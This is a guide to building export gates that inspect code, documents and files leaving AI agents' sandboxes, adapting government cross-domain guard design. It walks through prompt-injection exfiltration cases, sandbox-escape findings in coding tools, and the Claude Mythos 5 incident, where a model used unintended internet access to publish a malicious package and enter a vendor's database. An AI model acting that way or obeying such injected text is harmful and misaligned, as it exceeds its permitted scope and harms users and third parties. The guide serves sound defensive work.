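# Inspecting the Code, Documents and Files That Leave an AI Agent's Sandbox

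## What leaves the sandbox and what a cross-domain guard does

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by running commands, using tools and writing files. Operators often run agents inside a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach. The results are of little use inside the sandbox, so code, documents and data routinely leave it. An export gate is the set of checks between the sandbox and whatever receives those files. Governments have used gates of this general kind since the late 1970s to move data between networks with different levels of trust. Their published advice largely applies to agents, but agents differ in ways that affect the gate's design.

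### Agents, sandboxes and artifacts

OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a developer guide, describes a sandbox as an isolated environment with its own filesystem, command line and installed programs, and with controlled access to outside systems. Developers can attach existing storage to it, such as company documents for the agent to summarise. Sandboxes on a user's own computer can provide less isolation. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the sandbox for the coding agent Codex determines which files the agent's commands may change and whether they may use the network. In the default mode for local work, the agent edits files in the project folder without asking.

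Anything the agent produces that leaves the sandbox is an artifact. OpenAI's examples include text files, data tables, screenshots and whole websites. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* lists Word documents, PDFs, presentations and spreadsheets with working formulas, all ready for immediate use.

How an artifact leaves the sandbox affects how it can be checked. In environments that OpenAI hosts, the agent saves its results to an output folder and the service publishes a copy that nobody can edit, according to OpenAI's *Files and artifacts*. This suits a gate because the recipient gets the same file that passed the checks. Each file can be up to 200 MiB. Each download fetches one artifact, so OpenAI suggests having the agent pack several results into a ZIP archive. A gate then has to open the archive and check every file in it. On a developer's own machine, there may be no separate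 copy. The agent writes into a folder that other programs are already reading, so a file has effectively left the sandbox as soon as it exists.

For example, a company that wants to know why its monthly spending totals are wrong might give an agent a folder of supplier invoices and a copy of the code repository for the program that reads them. The agent returns a patch (a set of changes to the code), a Word report with a chart of spending by supplier, and a CSV file (a table stored as plain text). A build server will compile and run the patched program. A finance manager will open the report and may forward it to a supplier, and the accounting system will load the CSV file. The invoices contain bank details and negotiated prices, and the sandbox also contains a password for the company's software library.

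### Damage and leaks

An artifact can do harm either by damaging whatever receives it or by leaking information that should have stayed in the sandbox.

Damage happens when a receiving program, meaning the software outside the sandbox that opens, scans, builds or runs an artifact, acts on a harmful part of it, called the payload. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven such weaknesses in four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load, scan or treat as safe, and did not need to break the sandbox itself. In Cursor, for instance, the agent could change a project's copy of the Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code. An editor extension outside the sandbox trusted that copy and ran it while looking for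 available interpreters, so code of the agent's choosing ran on the user's machine.

These demonstrations came from Pillar, a security company that sells a product for monitoring this kind of handoff. Still, the vendors fixed most of the flaws. Google accepted both Antigravity findings as valid but lowered their ratings because it considered them hard to exploit.

What an agent can leak depends on what its sandbox contains. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* assumes that code written by an agent can reach the files, credentials and network available to its environment. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for Anthropic's file-storage service. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded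 them to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because the product needs to reach Anthropic's servers. Anthropic has since added a check that rejects any key other than the one issued to that sandbox. Similar hidden instructions could direct an agent to copy the files' contents into a report instead of uploading them.

Checking for damage requires knowledge of the receiving program, since a line that is harmless in one program may be a command in another. To check for leaks, the guard needs to know what is secret and who will read the file, so a virus scanner doesn't help. In the invoice example, the chart in the Word report may contain the full table of figures behind it. If the manager forwards the report to a supplier, that supplier learns what its competitors charge, even though no software has malfunctioned. The patch could do both kinds of harm at once, with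 an altered build script in one file and the library password in another.

### Three causes, and why the gate should ignore them

Anthropic sorts the security risks of agents by origin, and the invoice example has a case of each. A user may misuse the agent, through malice or carelessness, as when an employee asks for a competitor's prices in a report bound for a supplier. The model may take a harmful action that nobody requested, such as switching off a test in the build settings because it cannot get the test to pass. An outsider may attack, often by prompt injection, which is text that makes an AI model follow instructions its user or operator did not give. A supplier could do this by hiding instructions in an invoice.

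In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher sent an employee a friendly request to run a ready-made prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read a file of cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The attacker was in effect an outsider, but the instruction came from the legitimate user, so a defence that looks for departures from the user's wishes would not have caught the attack.

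An incident in July 2026 involved both operator error and misbehaviour by the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a misconfigured test environment, run by a third party, gave Claude models access to the internet during security evaluations. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Anthropic found that its models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet, and were willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. According to the AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* page, the package compromised a real security company, which received malware regardless of whether the operator or the model was at fault.

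A gate can inspect a file but seldom has access to its history. An altered build script looks the same whether an employee requested the change, the model made it on its own, or a supplier planted the idea. A check that works for only one of these causes therefore relies on a guess about the cause. The Australian Signals Directorate (2019), which is responsible for Australia's government cyber security, also says that the source of a threat to government systems is unlikely to matter and that designers should prepare for all sources. Anthropic makes a similar argument for hard boundaries, which is that no user, model or attacker can get a credential out of the sandbox if it never enters.

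The cause does affect how well a leak is hidden. A careless export leaves the library password in plain text, where a search for known secrets will find it, while a deliberate one may encode it. The Directorate warns that searching for forbidden words will not, by itself, stop someone who intends to remove data. A gate that has to ignore causes must therefore assume that data may be concealed, which makes it more expensive than one built for accidents. Once the gate has blocked a file, the cause is worth investigating, because a hostile supplier and a faulty model need different remedies.

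### Guards, high sides and low sides

These government systems connect security domains, which are sets of systems that one owner runs under one security policy. A ministry's secret network is one domain and its ordinary office network is another. The Directorate also counts a test network with looser rules than the main one, and the internet, which has no defined policy. An agent's sandbox fits the definition too.

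When two domains connect, the more trusted one is the high side and the less trusted one is the low side. Data moving from low to high is an import, and data moving from high to low is an export. If both domains have the same classification, the system's owner treats its own domain as the high side and everything else as low.

A cross-domain solution is an assured system that controls what data passes between domains of different trust. It blocks everything by default and lets through only data that conforms to a policy set in advance. The guard is the part that inspects the data and determines whether it may pass, although some documents use "guard" for the whole system. A guard controls what a network connection carries, whereas a firewall mostly controls which connections may exist. To do this, the guard performs a protocol break, which means it ends the incoming connection, takes out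 the content, and sends only that content onward over a new connection.

Many cross-domain solutions also contain a data diode, a device that physically limits data flow to one direction. On an import path, a diode prevents secrets from flowing back out through the same link. It does not inspect the data, so an infected document can pass through. The Directorate therefore considers a diode inadequate without other checks. Where data has to move both ways, the Directorate recommends two physically separate paths, commonly a pair of diodes with different filters on each. A filter is a program that checks or changes one kind of content.

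Designers built the earliest guards to strip sensitive information from data leaving classified systems. One early example, the ACCAT guard, sent email out of a classified system through a human reviewer. Later guards automated more of the work. The Secure Network Server Mail Guard checked addresses against approved lists, compared security labels, filtered attachments by type and verified digital signatures. Guards only later began checking imports, to keep harmful data out of the protected network.

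The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), recommends starting from the data flows an organisation needs, and rejects the idea that a single appliance between two networks can eliminate risk. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes the result as a pipeline, a sequence of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones. Defence and intelligence bodies have been the main users of cross-domain systems, but the NCSC now addresses its advice to any organisation that expects targeted attacks and would suffer badly from one.

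### Where the comparison with agents bends

A classic guard mainly protects the high side against malware on import and against leaks on export. The Australian Signals Directorate's (2025) rules for moving data by hand make the same distinction. They require a scan for malicious and active content when data comes in, and they ask that a trustworthy person review and authorise the release of data from secret systems.

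This division of labour works because the high side is usually both more secret and more trustworthy. An agent's sandbox may hold private documents and passwords, which makes it the high side for secrecy. But it also runs a model that reads text from strangers and executes code it wrote itself, so its output deserves the suspicion normally kept for the low side.

| Transfer | Source | Main danger | Checks needed |
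|---|---|---|---|
| Classic import, low to high | Untrusted | Damage to the receiver | Malware scanning, conversion to safer formats |
| Classic export, high to low | Trusted, holds secrets | Leak | Content and label checks, authorised release |
| Export from an agent's sandbox | Untrusted, may hold secrets | Damage and leak | Both sets |

The contrast is one of degree, because guard designers have long known that the high side can become a threat. The Directorate's shorter introduction notes that threats can also come from the trusted side, and its fuller guidance includes an attacker who sends malware up to the high side to bring secrets down. For an agent's sandbox, designers have to assume that the high side is a threat. The Directorate also concedes that "high" and "low" fit best where secrecy is the main concern, and that the relationship may differ for critical infrastructure. Not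 every sandbox holds secrets. An agent that works on public data without credentials has little to leak, so its gate can concentrate on preventing damage.

The material crossing the gate is different too. Some of the traffic between government and military systems consists of fixed-format messages, in which every field has a known place and meaning. The Directorate warns that confidence in the checks falls as the data becomes more complex, and advises limiting the number of permitted file types. A coding agent mainly produces software, which is among the most complex kinds of data and is meant to be executed. As Cohen and colleagues point out, an agent can also adapt, retry and combine features in ways that a fixed policy did not anticipate. If the gate returns a detailed reason for each refusal, the agent can use it to adjust its next attempt.

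Cost also limits the comparison. The Directorate expects a cross-domain solution to cost far more to run securely than other systems of similar scale, and the company with the invoices probably has no use for a hardware diode. It can still block files by default and arrange its checks so that no file bypasses them. It also needs both sets of checks on each of its three files. A person or program has to confirm that the patch doesn't change the build server's settings or contain the library password. The Word report needs a check for active content and another for figures that its readers should not have. Even the CSV file could contain a cell that a spreadsheet program treats as a formula, or a column of bank details that nobody asked for.

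## Deciding what may leave and which programs will act on it

The first step in building an export gate is to list every route by which data can leave the sandbox, the artifacts that the work requires, and the programs that will receive and handle each artifact. The gate refuses anything not listed.

The invoice company's agent should return a patch for a build server, a Word report for a finance manager and a CSV file for an accounting system. After an hour's work, the project folder may also contain test results, plain-text copies of the invoices, notes the agent wrote for its own later use and new settings for its tools. A gate that copies the whole folder releases these too.

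Cross-domain solutions also refuse by default, because the company knows what it ordered and can list every permitted artifact, while nobody can list every harmful one. Mistakes in a permitted list also show up sooner, since the recipient complains when the gate blocks a needed file, and the company then adds it. A dangerous file missing from a list of forbidden ones passes unnoticed until something goes wrong.

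### Programs that act on a file unasked

A file does harm only when a program acts on it, and many programs act on files that no one has opened. Git, which most developers use to track changes to code, can run small scripts called hooks when certain events occur, such as saving a new version of the project. A hook is only text until it is in the right folder, where Git will run it at the next such event. Versions of Cursor before 2.5 did not properly protect a project's Git settings, so an agent under prompt injection could write a hook that later ran outside the sandbox. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, the user did not need to do anything, because Git runs these commands automatically.

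The list of receiving programs has to include ones that people don't think of as opening the file. Cohen and colleagues point to programs on a developer's machine such as editor extensions that look for interpreters, Git integrations that scan repositories, and task runners that load a project's tasks. They describe a sandbox's boundary as three layers: what the agent can run, what it can write, and what programs outside the sandbox later do with what it wrote. The most interesting failures they found were in the third layer, which a sandbox cannot control if it restricts only the agent.

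It also matters when a program acts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a repository to review a proposed change, and its settings file contained a hook. Claude Code read the settings as it started, before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so the hook ran. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait to read such settings until the user has accepted the folder.

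When a person reviews the agent's work before it is used, opening the project in a full-featured editor may let the editor act on the files before the reviewer has read them. The reviewer's own tools therefore belong on the list of programs that will act on the files. A plain text viewer is safer than an editor with many extensions.

The receiving program can be another agent. Anthropic expects more of what an agent reads to persist between sessions, in memory, instruction files and shared folders. Hidden instructions that reach any of these will load again each time an agent starts. After the February phishing exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in the company's Slack for discussion, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The staff then added a distinctive string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up. The invoice company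 has the same problem if the finance manager saves the report to a shared drive that an office AI assistant searches.

### The Pillar findings

Pillar's July 2026 series, mentioned earlier for the flaw in Cursor's handling of Python, covers seven findings. Cohen and colleagues sort them into four failure modes.

| Product | What crossed the boundary | Failure mode | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
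| Cursor | Written file: a project's copy of the Python interpreter | Project configuration that works as code | Cursor fixed it in version 3.1.2 |
| Cursor | Written file: Git settings in a folder with an unexpected name | Project configuration that works as code | Cursor fixed it in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Written file: settings containing a hook | Project configuration that works as code | Cursor fixed it in version 3.0.0 |
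| Antigravity | Written file: a task for the editor to run | Project configuration that works as code | Google accepted it as valid but lowered its rating |
| Codex | Command: a Git command on the "safe" list | Commands approved by name alone | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty |
| Antigravity | System features of macOS | Sandbox rules that allow by default | Google accepted it as valid but lowered its rating |
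| Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Local service: Docker | Privileged service outside the sandbox | Cursor fixed it; the other two products' developers did not treat it as a flaw |

In all four findings about written files, a program outside the sandbox treats the agent's file as trusted configuration. Developers have long used such files to set how their machines build, test and launch a project. This was reasonably safe while people wrote the files and colleagues reviewed them. The hook in Cursor ran when the agent finished its turn, and could keep running after later turns. *CVE-2026-48124* (2026), an entry published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity of this flaw at 8.5 out of 10.

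The finding about Git settings shows the risk of protecting files by name. Cursor's sandbox protected Git's settings by their path, or location in the file system. But Git lets a project keep those settings in a folder with a different name, which the rules did not cover. This finding came only months after Cursor had fixed the earlier flaw with hooks.

The remaining three findings do not depend on an outside program picking up a file:

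- Codex let certain commands run without approval because their names suggested that they only displayed information. One of these was a Git command that could do much more when given particular options.
- Antigravity's sandbox on macOS permitted everything except a list of forbidden operations. The list missed some features of the operating system that could start programs outside the sandbox.
- Docker runs software in separate containers and relies on a background service with wide powers over the machine. An agent that could reach this service could use it to do things that the sandbox stopped the agent from doing directly. In Cursor's case, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-73218*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the agent could read and change the user's home directory and run commands without a further permission prompt.

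An export gate that inspects files could therefore have caught at most four of the seven. Preventing the others requires changes to the sandbox itself, such as denying actions by default, checking the full command, and blocking access to Docker unless the task needs it. On a developer's own machine, a gate would have missed even those four, because a local program can pick up a file almost as soon as the agent writes it. Cohen and colleagues note that build servers and online services usually offer a place to log or inspect what arrives, while a developer's machine has none by default. For the invoice company, the simplest solution is to run the agent on a separate copy of the repository and bring back only the patch.

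### Whether the vendors' answers settle the matter

Cursor fixed all four flaws that affected it, although the interpreter flaw remained until version 3.1.2, as NVD's *CVE-2026-73217* (2026) confirms. Pillar's summary lists the Docker finding simply as fixed, but of the three vendors whose products had much the same opening, only Cursor regarded it as a flaw. Cursor fixed it, while OpenAI classed the report as informational and the developers of Gemini CLI called it documented behaviour, according to a later account of the work by Cohen and colleagues.

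Google lowered its two ratings because an attacker would first have to deceive the user, or get the user to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that Google did not patch either flaw, and that Pillar objects that developers take this risk every day. Google's argument may be fair as an estimate of how often such attacks will succeed, but it is less useful to someone designing a gate, who already has to assume that the agent may write something harmful, for whatever reason. The designer needs to know whether a receiving program would act on the file, and in Antigravity the editor would have run the task that the agent wrote.

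Pillar sells a product in this area, but other sources support the basic facts. Official databases list three of the four Cursor flaws, and OpenAI paid a bounty for the Codex flaw.

The vendors' disagreement fits what Plaskett (2026) reports in *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*, a guide from the security firm NCC Group. He found it hard to tell which attacks the makers of coding agents would count as flaws and which they would call intended behaviour. He also found that a flaw in one agent often turned up in another, because the products had similar designs. A company that uses several of these tools should therefore check all of them when one vendor announces a fix. It should also write its own list of what may leave the sandbox, since a vendor may define the boundary more narrowly than the company would.

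The failures suggest how to write that list. An entry for a command should cover the whole command, including its options and the folder and settings it runs with, because it's hard to tell from the name alone what a command will do. An entry for a folder should apply to the place where a file actually ends up. Anthropic gives the example of a symbolic link, a small file that points to another location. If the gate checks the path before following the link, a link inside an approved folder can lead outside it.

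Cohen and colleagues also advise tracking whether each file came from the user, the repository or the agent. They would require explicit approval whenever an agent creates or changes something that runs automatically outside the sandbox. Requiring approval is sensible as long as the requests are rare, since people who see many stop reading them. For most exports, it is easier to leave files that run automatically off the permitted list.

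### Exits that the list misses

An inventory of exits may miss some, because sandboxes have more openings than their users tend to expect. When Plaskett reviewed Claude Code, Cursor and Codex in May 2026, the command-line version of Claude Code ran without a sandbox by default and relied on permission rules. When the user turned the sandbox on, it covered shell commands and any programs they started, but not all of the agent's other tools. All three products also let some actions run outside the sandbox, usually with the user's permission. A diagram that shows the agent inside a box will leave out all of these exits.

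Network access is harder to describe accurately, because allowing an address allows every function that the agent can reach there. In the Claude Cowork incident described earlier, a user's files left through an approved address, where the agent could upload files to any Anthropic account. Anthropic had thought of its list of approved addresses as a filter on destinations, but now thinks that such a list is better understood as a grant of capabilities.

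To fix this, Anthropic put a new check on access keys in a proxy, a program that relays network traffic. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. It runs inside Cowork's virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot tell whether a request came from Cowork or from another customer. Anthropic notes that it had built the filter that failed itself, and that the standard isolation software around the filter worked.

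The invoice company has a similar weakness. Its sandbox holds a password for the company's software library so that the agent can download packages. If the same password permits uploads, the agent can also send code out through the library, and every program that installs packages from the library is a receiving program. The company should write "download from the library" on its list and issue a password that permits only downloads.

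Even that may not be enough if an approved server passes data on. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes such a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolation. Researchers at AIR, a security startup, found that a specially made digital certificate could cause an approved server to contact an attacker's server, and so carry data out. The sandbox never communicated with the attacker's server, so its records looked normal. In October 2026 AIR said that Vercel needed more time to fix the flaw, and that it had found no sign of anyone using it. Vercel acknowledges that an agent needs only one network path that the security design overlooked.

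### The Mythos 5 package

The package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded to PyPI left through an internet connection that nobody knew was open, and went to receiving programs that nobody had listed. Anthropic published a detailed assessment of the incident in September 2026. The model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret information. It had been told that it had no internet access, but the exercise's machines were connected, and Claude found credentials that let it reach the real internet.

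During the exercise, Claude also found a document stating that one of the fictional company's users regularly installed a certain Python package. No such package existed on PyPI, so Claude decided to publish a malicious one under that name and wait for the user to install it. It spent most of the session trying to get a PyPI account, and eventually published three versions of the package.

PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but fifteen outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security vendors that install new packages in isolated environments to examine them. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials during the installation, and Claude used them to get into that vendor's live database. When Claude published the package, it did not know that the vendor existed, according to the first account of the incident, Anthropic's *Investigating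 three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

No one can list all the programs that will receive a package published to a public repository, because anyone may install it and some machines do so automatically. Quick removal did not prevent the damage because the scanners had already acted. A company whose agents write packages should block the agents from sending anything to public repositories and have a separate, authorised process publish whatever is meant for the public.

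The incident also shows that a written instruction is a poor substitute for a closed exit. Anthropic replayed parts of the session with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Claude stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the exercise would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The invoice company can run a smaller version of this check by trying to reach addresses that should be blocked from inside its sandbox.

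Mythos 5 also caused harm in a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, where it had internet access by design, as Anthropic explained in August. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub. General web access lets an agent reach every site that accepts uploads, comments or proposed code changes. An agent that only needs to read documentation should have access to only a few named sites, through a proxy that blocks submissions.

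### A release table for the invoice example

Once the company has closed all but one of the sandbox's exits, it can decide what may leave through that one. The table below has a row for each combination of artifact and receiving program.

| Artifact | Receiving program | Automatic actions | Permitted format | Checks required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Reviewer's editor and Git | May look for interpreters, scan the repository, load tasks and run hooks | Text changes to named source files | No changes to settings, hooks or links; no passwords or invoice data |
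| Patch | Build server | Compiles the program and runs its build scripts and tests | Same patch, applied to a clean copy of the repository | No unapproved changes to build scripts or tests; build runs without access to other systems |
| Word report | Finance manager's copy of Word | Displays the document and may load linked content | Word document without macros, outside links or embedded files; charts as pictures | No active content or hidden data; figures suitable for the manager |
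| Word report | Supplier's copy of Word | Same as for the manager | Separate version for each supplier | No other supplier's prices or bank details |
| CSV file | Accounting system | Loads every row into the accounts | Fixed columns for month, supplier number and total | Correct columns, data types and ranges; totals agree with the invoices |
| CSV file | Spreadsheet program, if someone opens the file to look at it | May treat some cells as formulas | Same fixed columns | No cell that a spreadsheet would read as a formula |
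| Anything else | None | None | None | Refuse, and record what the agent tried to send |

Some of these rows are easy to forget. The company ordered the CSV file for its accounting system, but an employee who wants to check the totals will probably open it in a spreadsheet first, so the permitted format has to be safe for both programs. Fixed columns are a simple way to do this, since a column that may contain only numbers cannot contain a formula or a bank account holder's name.

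The supplier's row also depends on people, because the manager forwards the report after the gate has checked it. The gate therefore cannot stop the wrong version from reaching a supplier. The company could have the agent write every report as though a supplier might read it, but the manager would then lose the comparison of suppliers that the report was meant to provide. Separate versions keep the comparison but require more checking, and the manager might attach the wrong file. A clear label on the first page and in the file name reduces that risk.

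The patch is the hardest artifact to restrict. A ban on changes to build scripts would be simple to enforce, but the spending totals may be wrong because of a fault in one of those scripts. The table therefore allows such changes with approval. The files inside a patch also need more detailed rules than one row can hold.

Somebody also has to keep the table up to date as the receiving software changes. The interpreter flaw in Cursor arose from how Microsoft's Python extension worked alongside Cursor's sandbox, so a table that listed only "Cursor" would have missed it. If a reviewer at the invoice company installs a new extension, the first row may need another automatic action and another check. The company can avoid much of this work by having reviewers read patches in a plain viewer and letting only the build server apply them.

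## Arranging the checks so that none can be skipped

The release table lists the checks that each file needs, but a company can have the right scanners and still release a file that none of them has checked. Someone may copy the file by another route, a scanner may crash mid-scan, or the agent may change the file after the scan. Guards deal with these failures mainly through how their components are ordered and connected.

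### A file's route through a guard

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019), which is part of the Australian Signals Directorate, describes the main features of the design. If the invoice company built a full guard, its Word report would take this route:

1. The agent submits the report to the guard, the only system outside the sandbox that it can reach. The guard blocks everything by default, so nothing leaves if the guard loses power.
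2. The guard receives the whole file and closes the connection, which is the first half of the protocol break. An attack hidden in the connection itself, such as a malformed network packet, does not travel on with the file.
3. The file crosses a data diode into a separate zone that contains the filters.
4. Each filter checks or changes the file and passes the result to the next one.
5. After the last filter, the file crosses a second diode. A sending component opens a new connection and delivers the file to the finance manager.

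Engineers call this arrangement a diode sandwich. If a malicious file takes over one of the filters, the attacker cannot use that filter to reach back into the sandbox for more secrets, and nobody outside can send the filter commands. The compromised filter can still send data out, so the later filters are still needed.

A diode rules out TCP, the protocol most transfers use. In TCP, the receiver acknowledges what it has received and the sender repeats anything that went missing, but no acknowledgement can travel back through a diode. The guard therefore switches to a protocol that needs no replies, such as UDP. The sender then gets no confirmation that the file arrived, and the receiving side needs another way to detect missing data, such as a checksum.

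Losing the replies is inconvenient, but it closes a possible leak. When an invoice enters the sandbox over an ordinary connection, acknowledgements travel back out, and a program inside could encode a password in their timing. This would be a covert channel, a means of communication that the system's designers did not intend. On the export path, the replies travel into the sandbox and could carry instructions to the agent.

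The agent still needs to know whether the gate accepted its report. The company can send the result over the separate import path as one of a few fixed codes, such as "accepted" or "wrong format". The Australian Cyber Security Centre also recommends limits on the size, number and type of transfers, with an alert or a block when traffic exceeds them. The invoice job should produce three files, so a twentieth file deserves attention even if it passes every filter.

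If any component fails, the gate has to hold the file. Much office software does the opposite, for example by delivering an email attachment when the virus scanner takes too long. The gate also has to distinguish a scanner that found nothing from one that did not finish, since both may return an empty list of problems. It should treat an encrypted archive it cannot open as a failed scan.

If the gate holds files whenever a filter fails, anyone who can crash a filter can stop exports, and a faulty agent might do so by accident. The gate can limit the disruption by quarantining the file that caused the failure and moving on to the next one, and a spare copy of the scanner also helps. A switch that lets staff skip a broken filter would restore service faster, but it would also give an attacker a reason to break the filter.

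### Four properties of a filter chain

An office of the US National Security Agency maintains the security requirements for the government's cross-domain solutions. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* describes this work and the office's improvement strategy, Raise the Bar. The first Raise the Bar standards date from 2018, according to Green Hills Software's *Raise the Bar*, and agencies have had to report their progress towards meeting them since January 2022.

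In US practice, filters should be redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable (RAIN). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes similar requirements in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. They are numbered enhancements to AC-4, the control that covers information flow.

| Property | Requirement | NIST enhancement | How the invoice gate could fail |
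|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | More than one filter checks each type of data | AC-4(27) | A single scanner checks Word files and misses a new kind of embedded object |
| Always invoked | Every file goes through every filter for its type | AC-4(28), AC-4(29) | The gate skips files above the scanner's size limit |
| Independent | The filters use different code and libraries, and run as separate processes | AC-4(27) | Two scanners rely on the same library to open Word files |
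| Non-bypassable | No route leads around the filters | AC-4(28) | The agent can also write to the shared drive |

AC-4(28) calls for a linear pipeline of filters, enforced with discretionary and mandatory access controls. Discretionary controls let the owner of a folder decide who may use it, while mandatory controls are rules that the operating system applies and the owner cannot change. In practice, each filter can read only from the folder that the previous filter writes to, and write only to the folder the next one reads. An attacker who takes over the first filter still cannot place a file directly in the release folder.

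AC-4(29) requires the software that coordinates the filters to confirm that they all finished without errors and ran in the right order. AC-4(31) requires the system to keep content that failed a filter from reaching the other side.

NIST warns that parallel filter paths for a single type of data can lead to bypasses and to filters that never run. Suppose the company sends small Word files through one scanner and large ones through two. An agent that splits its report into several small files avoids the second scanner, perhaps unintentionally. In a linear chain, every file takes the same path, and if a filter is missing, the file stops there because nothing passes it along.

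Different types of data can still have their own chains, since the CSV file and the Word report need different filters. The component that identifies the type then becomes critical, and it should refuse any file that it cannot identify or that fits two types. A company can also run several filters at once to save time, provided that a final step waits for all their results and never counts a missing result as a pass.

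### How much independence is worth

NIST's definition of independence requires more than buying two products. Its example is a pair of JPEG filters that use JPEG libraries from different vendors.

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful files. If their failures are independent, a harmful file has a 1% chance (0.10 × 0.10) of getting past both.

Now suppose that both filters use the same library to open files, and that the library fails to show them the harmful part of 5% of these files. Both filters miss all of that 5%. Each still misses 10% overall, so the other half of its misses must come from the remaining 95% of files. Its miss rate there is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.26%. If the filters' failures on those files are independent, the share that gets past both is:

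0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² ≈ 0.053, or about 5.3%

The shared library has made the pair more than five times worse, although neither filter has a higher miss rate than before. The same method gives the results for other arrangements:

| Arrangement, with filters that each miss 10% | Harmful files released per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One filter | 100 |
| Two independent filters in a chain | 10 |
| Two filters in a chain that share the faulty library | 53 |
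| Three filters in a chain that all share the faulty library | 50 |
| Two filters that share the library, then an independent third | 5 |
| Two independent filters on parallel paths, if a refused file may try the other path | 190 |

Adding a third filter barely helps if it uses the same library, because the shared fault alone lets through 50 files per 1,000, but one with a different library cuts the number that get through by nine-tenths. The parallel arrangement is worse than a single filter, because a harmful file gets out if either filter misses it.

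These figures are averages over many harmful files. An attacker who discovers the library's fault can use it in every file, and both filters will miss them all. An agent that keeps adjusting a refused file might find the fault without knowing it exists. The calculation is therefore more accurate for accidents than for deliberate attacks.

Even filters with separate code can fail on the same files, because two programming teams can misread the same ambiguous passage in a file format's specification, and some files are hard for any filter to analyse. Similarly, an AI model that reviews an agent's work may well overlook the same mistakes as the agent if both are the same model.

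Extra filters also block more legitimate files. If two independent filters each wrongly refuse 2% of good files, the chain refuses about 4%. Each filter also adds code that the company has to maintain and an attacker might exploit. The Australian Cyber Security Centre asks for layered controls and the simplest possible design, but these aims conflict at some point. For the invoice company, replacing one of two similar scanners is probably a better use of money than adding a third. It should ask both vendors which libraries their products contain, because competing products often include the same open-source code.

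### Releasing exactly what the filters inspected

A check applies only to the bytes the filter read, so the gate should first copy the file to storage the agent cannot alter, then inspect and release only that copy.

The gate can then use a hash to make sure it releases the right file. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash when it is calculated with a modern method such as SHA-256.

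Some filters change the file, for instance by removing its macros, so one hash is not enough to track it. Each filter should record the hashes of the file it received and the file it passed on. The release component recalculates the hash of the copy it holds and checks that the records connect that copy to the original submission without a gap. A scan that ran before the last change is weak evidence about the final version, so the last checks have to run after that change.

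Under AC-4(32), the process that moves content from one filter pipeline to another has a similar job. It checks the filters' records and confirms that the content those records refer to has completed filtering, but it does no filtering itself.

A flaw that security researchers published in September 2026 shows what happens without this comparison. Coding agents can install plugins from online marketplaces, and attackers have taken over the repositories behind some of these plugins. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* mentions earlier research on 925 hijacked skills, a common kind of add-on, which affected 134,000 agents. Marketplaces responded with pinning, which means they review one version of a plugin and record its commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies an exact snapshot of the code. The agent should then install only that snapshot.

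Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version of a plugin, but none of them checked what they had received. In most of these products, the weakness arose because Git can read the same string as either a commit's identifier or the name of a branch, a line of development that can change at any time. The owner of a plugin's repository could use this ambiguity to deliver different code while the agent reported that it had cleanly installed the reviewed version. Gemini CLI fetched the right commit but could then put other code on the disk. The user did not have to click anything, and the malicious plugin would have had the same access as the employee running the agent.

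The fix is to identify the code on the disk after the download and stop unless it matches the pin. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this takes one line of code. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their products. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not fixed Copilot, and Google did not intend to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

AIR sells an alternative to the open marketplaces, so its claim that the flaw is the first of its kind in the agent supply chain needs some caution. The fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI support the finding itself. AIR also makes the useful point that a marketplace can reduce the risk by accepting plugins only from hosts that forbid confusing branch names, but cannot check what ends up on a user's machine, so the check belongs there. In the invoice example, the gate should send the patch's hash to the build server separately from the patch, and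 the server should recalculate the hash before building anything.

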